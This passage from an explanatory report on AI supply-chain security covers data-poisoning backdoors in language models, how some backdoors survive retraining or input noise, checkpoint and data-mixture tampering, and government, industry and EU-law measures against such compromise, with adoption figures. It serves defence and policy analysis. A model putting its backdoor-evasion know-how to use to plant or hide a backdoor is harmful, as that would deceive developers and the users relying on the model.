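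Backdoors planted through poisoned data may be easier to analyse. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the trigger's rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

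This result helps most after an incident has provided examples of the trigger. A company examining a new model usually has no examples, and Kaneko's proof provides no method for getting them or for detecting whether a backdoor exists. The proof also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as someone who publishes an altered model can do.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, because they showed how to make the signature-based backdoor survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor that depends on tiny changes, but only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design a backdoor to withstand it. The developer could instead prove that it trained the model correctly, but the proof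 would also have to cover how it chose the random starting numbers.

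## What do official guidance and law ask for, and how far is it done?

Voluntary official guidance recommends that organisations verify AI components when they acquire them, keep an inventory of them, and continue to test models and review suppliers. The European Union also places legal duties on companies that supply digital products or high-risk AI systems there, but most of the duties that concern third-party components start in December 2027 or later. Available measurements suggest that many developers still skip some of the recommended steps.

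### The joint guidance from eight agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre cited earlier, led the main government guidance on AI supply chains. It partnered with South Korea's National Intelligence Service, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security agencies or offices of Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

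The Australian page lists the guidance as first published on 16 October 2025 and last updated on 5 March 2026, so citations with either year can refer to the same guidance. It doesn't show whether the partners joined at the start or with the update. The agencies relate their advice to MITRE ATLAS's entry on AI supply-chain compromise, AML.T0010, and NCSC New Zealand's nearly identical copy of the guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, links directly to that entry.

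The guidance divides the supply chain into five categories: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The table shows when organisations should carry out the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Applies to | One-off or recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine outside data and test it before use | Data | Once per dataset |
| Check hashes and signatures | Data, models, software | Mainly once, on retrieval |
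| Choose file formats that cannot run code | Models | Once per model |
| Keep a register of approved model versions | Models | Updated with each new version |
| Test performance and security | Models | At the start and periodically |
| Monitor inputs and outputs | Models | Continuous |
| Maintain bills of materials for AI and software | Whole system | Throughout the system's life |
| Scan software for malware and test its behaviour | Software | No interval given |
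| Enforce signed drivers and verified boot | Hardware | Each time the machine starts or loads a driver |
| Assess suppliers' security | Services | At the start, with continued monitoring |

Most of the recurring checks concern behaviour or suppliers, while the agencies recommend checking a model's files mainly when a company retrieves them. A company that follows this advice, or ATLAS's mitigations, could miss a file that someone replaces on its server after approval.

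The agencies warn that regularly comparing a model's answers with a historical dataset is worthless if someone has also poisoned that dataset.

Two of the recommendations are stronger than the evidence supports. The guidance suggests that users could build a model from its published components and confirm the result with a checksum. This works for much ordinary software but is far harder for a trained model. The guidance also suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use to reduce some poisoning, but in the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning removed only some backdoors.

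The agencies also report that attackers are already poisoning training data, and that research from 2025 found several organisations had been victims. They name no dataset or victim, so readers cannot tell how serious the attacks were or whether any planted a backdoor.

For services that a company cannot inspect, the guidance recommends contracts that set out each side's responsibilities and require suppliers to report incidents. It also recommends considering a right to audit suppliers. Such a contract could also require a hosted-model provider to announce every model change, which would help the company interpret a failed behavioural probe.

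The joint guidance has no separate category for agent tools. The agencies note that AI agents may raise separate security concerns and refer readers to more specific advice, such as OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. A company that followed only the joint guidance could therefore approve an email tool and never check its description again.

### What the Coalition for Secure AI adds

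*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain*, which the industry group Coalition for Secure AI approved on 12 June 2025, recommends more frequent file checks, with a model's signature verified after training, before deployment and continuously while the model is in use. It gives no interval for the checks during use, but the principle is close to continuous integrity checking.

The Coalition's guidance also covers attacks inside the developer's training process. Long training runs save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which training can resume after a failure. An insider could alter a recent checkpoint and force a restart, so that the rest of the training builds on the altered copy. To prevent this, the Coalition recommends signing each checkpoint and verifying it before training continues.

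Attackers could also target the mixture of training data. A developer might draw 80% of the training text from highly trusted sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums. An attacker who has poisoned some forum posts could increase their influence by raising the forums' share. The hash of every document would still match, so the Coalition recommends keeping a tamper-proof record of these shares along with the hashes.

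Other controls include:

- having a second person review changes to the code that defines a model's architecture
- refusing to deploy models that lack proper provenance
- recording which software functions a model's program normally calls, then investigating unusual calls, such as an unexpected network connection
- limiting a model to functions that only read information, where possible

The last control would protect the company's files but could not be used for an assistant that has to send email. The Coalition's tables match threats with controls but don't include detection rates or costs, so they are little help in choosing which controls to adopt first.

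The Coalition criticises existing frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, for putting too little emphasis on provenance, cryptographic checks and pre-trained models from untrusted sources. The criticism about pre-trained models is too broad, because ATLAS has listed compromised models as a supply-chain technique since 2021.

### How SAFE-AI connects ATLAS to federal security controls

US federal agencies generally secure their systems by selecting controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), identifies 100 of these controls that AI may affect and matches them to threats in ATLAS, separately for a system's environment, software platform, models and data.

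SAFE-AI's controls for a compromised model (AML.T0010.003), for example, come from the catalogue's supply-chain family and include SR-04 on provenance and SR-06 on reviewing suppliers. An assessor can use SAFE-AI's interview questions to find out whether an agency has applied them. Agencies can thus include AI in security reviews they already carry out.

The mapping lists SI-07, the NIST control for detecting unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, under backdoors and malware but in none of its four supply-chain entries. An agency that selected controls from those four entries alone could collect provenance records without checking whether its files had changed.

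NIST's risk process has seven steps, and SAFE-AI adds guidance to three: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. Kressel and colleagues leave the monitoring step largely unchanged, but they recommend continual testing in several entries because a trusted supplier may have been compromised without knowing it.

SAFE-AI dates from April 2025, almost a year before MITRE added the sub-technique for agent tools to ATLAS. It is MITRE's advice, and its cover states that it is not an official government position.

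### What the EU requires

Two EU laws turn parts of this advice into legal duties.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14) | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | 11 September 2026 |
| Exercise due diligence over third-party components (Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13) | The same manufacturers | 11 December 2027 |
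| Protect high-risk AI systems against attacks (AI Act, Article 15) | Providers of systems for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duty under Article 15 | Providers of AI covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Article 13, as reproduced on the legal website SpringLex, requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, such as software packages, so that those components do not compromise the product's security.

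Developers of free components often have no such duty. Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, supplying an open-source component for others to build into their products counts as commercial only if its original manufacturer makes money from it. Donations from companies that use the component do not alone make it commercial. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects meant for commercial use, such as some foundations, are "open-source software stewards" and face lighter rules.

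If the company built its assistant only for its own employees, the Act would probably not apply, because the company would not be supplying the assistant to anyone else. If it sold the assistant to other businesses, it would be a manufacturer and would be responsible for the packages inside.

The Act covers remote processing, such as a hosted model, only if the manufacturer developed it, or had it developed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Directive 2022/2555 separately covers cloud providers of medium size or larger, but the company selling the assistant would still have limited ways to detect a change to the model.

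##### Reporting since September 2026

The Act generally applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. According to TechTarget, severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product, which is what happens in many supply-chain attacks.

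European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the timetable:

1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem.
2. It sends a full notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

The manufacturer submits these reports through a single online platform. They go to a national incident response team and normally, at the same time, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, though it can delay this in exceptional cases for security reasons.

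Sources disagree about whether stewards must report from September 2026. TechTarget includes them, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* names only manufacturers for that date and adds stewards "once applicable". ENISA runs the platform, so its account is more convincing.

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the reporting duty also covers products sold before the Act fully applies, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. However, the duty applies only to problems the manufacturer knows about, and manufacturers do not have to search all their old products for them. A company that never checks its components may therefore have nothing to report.

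The deadlines are also too long to stop a fast attack. PyPI removed both malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026 in less than three hours, whereas a manufacturer has a day to send its first warning. A report could still help authorities find and clean systems that had already installed the malware.

#### Article 15 of the AI Act

As adopted in 2024, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, such as a base model with a backdoor. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test or how often to run it.

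An assistant that answers questions about leave rules is unlikely to count as high-risk. One that ranked job applicants normally would.

These duties were to apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the delay covers the whole part of the Act containing the requirements for high-risk systems, and that a later date applies to AI in products under Annex I.

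The European Union's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the extra burden on companies partly to delays in the technical standards that were supposed to show providers how to comply. Until those standards are ready, providers know they must address poisoned components but have less guidance on what regulators will accept as sufficient.

The Cyber Resilience Act expressly lets organisations set stricter requirements for the products they buy, so the company could demand signed releases and prompt incident reports from its suppliers without waiting for either law.

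### How far do developers follow this advice?

Kressel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that software bills of materials were not widely used and that this limited their value as a defence. They gave no figure for adoption, but studies described earlier include some figures for related practices.

| Recommended practice | Nearest measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid model formats that can run code | 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories contained pickle-based model files | Qin and colleagues |
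| Install only approved versions | An estimated 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March 2026 were not pinned | PyPI |
| Document a model's contents | Automatically generated bills of materials for 97,940 models averaged 54.3 out of 100 for completeness | *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* |
| Let others reproduce a converted model | None of 198 popular GGUF repositories recorded enough information | Liu and Tsai |
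| Know the organisation's own supply chain | 78% of 18 survey participants reported limited or partial visibility | Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre |

None of these figures measures the share of public models that are signed, of packages published with attestations, or of organisations that keep an AI inventory. The completeness score, for example, reflects how much information publishers make available, not how many supply an inventory.

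The first four rows come from repositories or download records and are more reliable than the survey, though the LiteLLM estimate covers only one package during one attack. Together they suggest that progress depends on how much work a practice requires. Publishers can often avoid pickle by choosing a different option when they save a model, but recording a conversion in enough detail for someone else to repeat it takes more work.

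A signature protects users only if somebody verifies it, so even an exact count of signed models would not show how many users were protected. The projects that Nguyen and colleagues examined did not regularly verify signatures.
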